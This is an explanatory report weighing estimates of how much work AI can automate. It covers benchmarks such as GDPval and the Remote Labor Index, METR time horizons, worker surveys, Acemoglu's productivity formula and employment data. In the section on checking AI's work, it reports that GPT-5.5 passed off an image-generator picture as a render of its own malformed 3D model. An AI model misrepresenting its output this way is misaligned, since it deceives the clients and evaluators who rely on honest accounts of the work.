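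The choice of figure also affects which workers appear most exposed. McKinsey's *Gen AI flips the script?* breaks down US automation potential by education. Generative AI raises it from 28 to 57 percent for people with a master's degree or doctorate, and from 54 to 63 percent for people who didn't finish high school. The increase is much larger for the most educated, in line with Goldman Sachs's high figures for legal and scientific work. But McKinsey's total is still higher for the least educated because it includes older machines that can do manual work, so using it to measure exposure to generative AI would reverse the ranking.

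The gap looks much smaller in Hatzius and colleagues' own chart of earlier estimates. It lists McKinsey's 2017 work at 23 percent, just below their own 25, although McKinsey's estimate of technical automation potential that year was about half of working time. They note only that they used the central case where a study gave a range. The 23 percent matches McKinsey's 2017 midpoint projection of the share of US work hours that would be automated by 2030. If the figure came from there, the chart compares a projection of adoption with Goldman Sachs's undated estimate of what AI could do.

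## What has AI taken over at work since 2023?

McKinsey and Goldman Sachs made their 2023 estimates by judging written descriptions of work. Since then, researchers have given AI real assignments, asked workers how much they use it, and tracked employment in the jobs that looked most exposed to it. These studies test some of the steps between what AI can do and how it affects jobs, but nobody has directly measured the share of work time it could automate.

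### Work products and whole projects

OpenAI's GDPval tests AI on work products from 44 occupations, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experienced professionals set the tasks and supplied their own solutions. Other experts in the same occupation then compared the AI's version with the human one, without knowing which was which. In the first results, in autumn 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 ranked highest, matching or beating the expert 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 12.4 percent for OpenAI's older GPT-4o. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* wrongly describes these figures as wins alone. In OpenAI's updated results, the best model reached about 74 percent.

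Newer models are harder to place on this scale. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests AI models, uses an adapted version of GDPval to rank models against each other instead of against people. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below its predecessor, which would mean losing roughly 56 of every 100 direct comparisons with it. The lower score may be because GPT-6 Astra took about half as many steps per task.

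AI does much worse on the Remote Labor Index, which the nonprofit Center for AI Safety developed with Scale Labs. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index launched, the best AI agent met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1 percent, based on the 218 projects that evaluators could assess before the US government restricted access to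 the model.

The gap between the two tests is more likely to come from the kind of work than from the pass mark or the length of the projects. GDPval consists mostly of documents, slides and spreadsheets that the AI can make from the files provided. Many of the freelance projects are 3D models, building plans, animations or audio, for which the AI has to operate professional software and detect when the result looks wrong. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the disagreement to the content and context of the tasks. A stricter pass mark probably doesn't explain the gap, because both tests use a professional's own work as the standard. The freelance projects are longer, averaging 29 hours against about 7 for GDPval, but the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall as projects got longer.

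Neither result is a share of all work. The freelance projects exclude anything that needs physical labour or direct contact with the client, and they include relatively little of the routine administration that makes up much of many office jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect AI systems that score higher on both tests to be more useful, but warn that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole profession. For example, GDPval could easily include the accounts clerk's emails, but neither test could include her phone calls to angry suppliers.

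The 15.8 percent figure is probably already too low for the best AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that on AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, Fable 5 scored 17.4 percent and GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 41.4 percent.

Checking AI's work remains a problem, however. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. The judge then passed 17.9 percent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human evaluators passed 6.25 percent. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a render of its own malformed 3D model. To catch this, someone has to open the 3D model in the right software. An employer who delegates such work to AI still needs someone skilled enough to inspect it, and that checking takes up some of the hours that look automatable.

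### Three working days of programming

AI has advanced furthest in software. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. This was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

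When the Remote Labor Index launched, the freelance projects that AI completed successfully included logos, advertisements and sound effects. This is good evidence that at least one of the 2023 estimates was too low in places, since Hatzius and colleagues left creative thinking, as well as programming, out of their list of activities suitable for automation.

But a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do any three days of a programmer's job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its software tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, and that the human times come from skilled people who are new to the project. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. AI's success also varies a lot among tasks of similar length. Of the tasks near the length that GPT-5 completed half the time, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed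 at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

AI is weaker still at work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models have improved on such tasks in a year, from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar".

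OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, of the tasks OpenAI's researchers assigned to its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The agents failed at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks, even though these are far shorter than METR's 27 hours. The two results are compatible if assigned work depends on context that METR deliberately removes from its tests.

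The 46 percent covers only the tasks the researchers handed to an agent, presumably ones they thought it could manage, so it is not a share of their working time. Few other employers have staff with as much practice at using AI. The figure could also understate how much work agents do, because it counts only tasks completed unaided, and an agent that fails may still do most of a task before a person finishes it.

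### Time spent, time saved, time automated

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming survey a nationally representative sample of Americans aged 18 to 64 about their use of generative AI at work. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used it for their jobs, according to Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. Workers as a whole spent 5.3 percent of their work hours using it and saved 2.1 percent.

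These figures are slightly lower than in May, when *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reported 45.2 percent of workers, 6.3 percent of hours and 2.2 percent saved. The drop could be due to summer holidays or chance. Over the longer term, time saved has risen, from 1.6 percent in the first quarter of 2025 to 2.2 percent a year later (Bick, Blandin and Deming, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*).

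Neither time spent using AI nor time saved is the same as time automated. Suppose the accounts clerk used to spend 6 hours a week drafting routine emails:

| What happens to the emails | Hours she uses AI | Hours saved | Hours automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| She writes them all herself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| She drafts them with AI in 4 hours | 4 | 2 | About 2 |
| Software answers them without her | 0 | 6 | 6 |

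Time spent using AI can fall as automation becomes more complete. A worker whose emails are now handled entirely by AI might also report no time saved, because she no longer thinks of them as her job. A survey of time saved can miss automation that workers don't see, and it depends on them guessing how long their work would have taken without AI. Survey answers also give only a rough measure of time spent using AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* estimated it at between 1.3 and 5.4 percent of work hours for November 2024.

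Time saved is the survey measure most comparable to McKinsey's projection for 2030, but only to the part that comes from generative AI, which is 8 points in the midpoint scenario and 1 in the slow one. Time saved would be just over 4 percent in early 2030 if it kept rising by about half a point a year, or almost 7 percent if it kept growing by a third each year. Both results fall between McKinsey's two figures.

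*AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38,375 adults in the summer of 2026, found that 9 percent of workers save at least eight hours a week and account for more than half of all the hours saved. Another 24 percent save between one and eight hours. Counting only the minimum for each group gives an average of 0.96 hours per worker, or 2.5 percent of a 38-hour week, so the survey's true total must be higher. The 2.1 percent estimate may therefore be too low, although people who think AI saves them a whole working day may be overestimating.

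The uneven savings fit what Bick, Blandin and colleagues found when they asked about particular tasks. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". According to the summary on the St. Louis Fed's page for the paper, at least a fifth of workers use AI on more than 40 percent of job tasks, but at least half use it on fewer than 3 percent. People doing very similar work often differ in whether they use AI at all. This suggests that much of the delay lies with workers and employers, since the same tools could presumably help the colleagues who don't use them.

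Surveys of use can't distinguish workers who ask AI for advice from those who delegate whole tasks to it. Anthropic's Economic Index is meant to do so by classifying conversations with Claude. It counts a conversation as automation if the person hands over a task with little back-and-forth. In the September 2025 edition, automation made up 77 percent of business use through Anthropic's programming interface, which companies use to build Claude into their own software, compared with about half of conversations in the Claude app. Coding was the largest category in both.

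But the index counts exchanges, so a two-line email counts the same as an afternoon of debugging, and it can't show whether anyone used the result. Bick and colleagues also warn that classifying chat logs puts too many chats into generic activities that many occupations share. The 77 percent is a share of what companies sent to Claude, so it is compatible with almost any share of total work time.

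### When automation is worth paying for

In 2024, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu argued in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* that the economic effects would be modest because much of the work that AI could do wouldn't be worth automating soon. From Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, he estimated that 19.9 percent of US tasks, weighted by wages, were exposed. He then borrowed an estimate from research on computer vision that automation would be cost-effective for 23 percent of exposed work, and applied it to the next ten years:

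0.199 × 0.23 ≈ 0.046

In "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI", Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would affect 4.6 percent of tasks within ten years. Based on two early experiments, he assumed that it would save 27 percent of labour costs on those tasks, or about 14.4 percent of their total costs. Multiplying 14.4 percent by 0.046 gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the whole decade. Goldman Sachs had forecast a gain of 1.5 percentage points a year, but in labour productivity, which is a somewhat different measure.

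The 23 percent is the weakest part of the calculation. A company may have to pay for a vision system that only inspects its bread rolls, while the same language model can draft letters, summarize contracts and write code for millions of customers. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel replied in *AI and Growth*, also in 2024, by putting other published values into Acemoglu's formula. They got gains of between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points a year, with a median of 0.68, about ten times his result. Whether the formula gives a large or small effect for AI depends on the values used.

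AI has since become much cheaper. In September 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model that scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, that score cost about 0.04 cents a question. AI can also do much more than Eloundou and colleagues had in mind in 2023, so both of the numbers Acemoglu multiplied should now be higher.

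Survey results also suggest that Acemoglu's estimate was too low. He projected that after ten years AI would save 27 percent of the labour on 4.6 percent of tasks, which works out to about 1.2 percent of all labour. Workers already reported saving 2.1 percent of their hours in August 2026, less than four years after ChatGPT appeared. The comparison is rough, because Acemoglu weighted tasks by wages and because people don't always use the time they save to produce more. Still, workers would have to have greatly overestimated their savings for the true figure to be as low as 1.2 percent.

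His broader point, that capability alone doesn't make automation worthwhile, has held up better. The price of a given level of ability is falling, but the best results often come from spending more. The Remote Labor Index launched with a maximum budget of $30 a project, and the Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 $150. About one in six of Fable 5's projects was acceptable, so if it spent the full $150 every time, each acceptable project would cost about $950, including the failures. The freelancers' average price was $633. Most projects should finish under budget, so $950 is an upper limit, and a 13-fold fall in price would reduce it to $73. Someone would still have to check the projects to find the acceptable ones.

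The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That may be a good investment for a company that sells AI, but it is far more than an accounts clerk earns in a day.

### What the job figures can show

The clearest sign of an effect on employment is among young people. In August 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in *No Widespread Displacement* that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. They did not find a general loss of jobs. The gap is consistent with AI doing the simpler work that companies used to give to beginners. It could also come partly from higher interest rates or a correction after heavy hiring in technology, since both would affect many of the same occupations.

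Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to a November 2026 report by Head Topics. Hiring of young Canadians also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause and makes it harder to attribute the entire loss of entry-level jobs to AI. The Stanford result could still be right, because the countries differ and a study of overall hiring could miss a change in a few occupations.

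AI should affect freelance work sooner, since clients can stop buying it without dismissing anyone. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang at UCLA followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers through more than two million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that they found demand fell about 7 percent in the most exposed categories. Freelancers' profiles and ratings also became less useful for predicting who got hired, it reports, while their hourly rates became more useful. AI can thus weaken workers' bargaining position even when most of the work remains. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours, so some of the lost demand may have moved elsewhere on the platform.

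Companies in the United States attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, according to a Goldman Sachs count that Fortune reported in December 2026. That is about 59,000 a year, or 0.2 percent of the 29 million jobs that Briggs said the economy destroys annually. The count could be too high if executives blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and too low because it misses employers who stop replacing people who leave. It also excludes jobs that AI creates, so it doesn't measure the net effect on employment. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction tied to data centers has added 319,000 jobs above trend.

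These figures can test a forecast of displacement, but they can't confirm or refute an estimate of technical potential. If all 100 of the town's accounts clerks still have jobs, their employers may not have bought the software, or may have given them other work. If only 63 are left, the software may have replaced the other 37, or the town's largest company may have closed.
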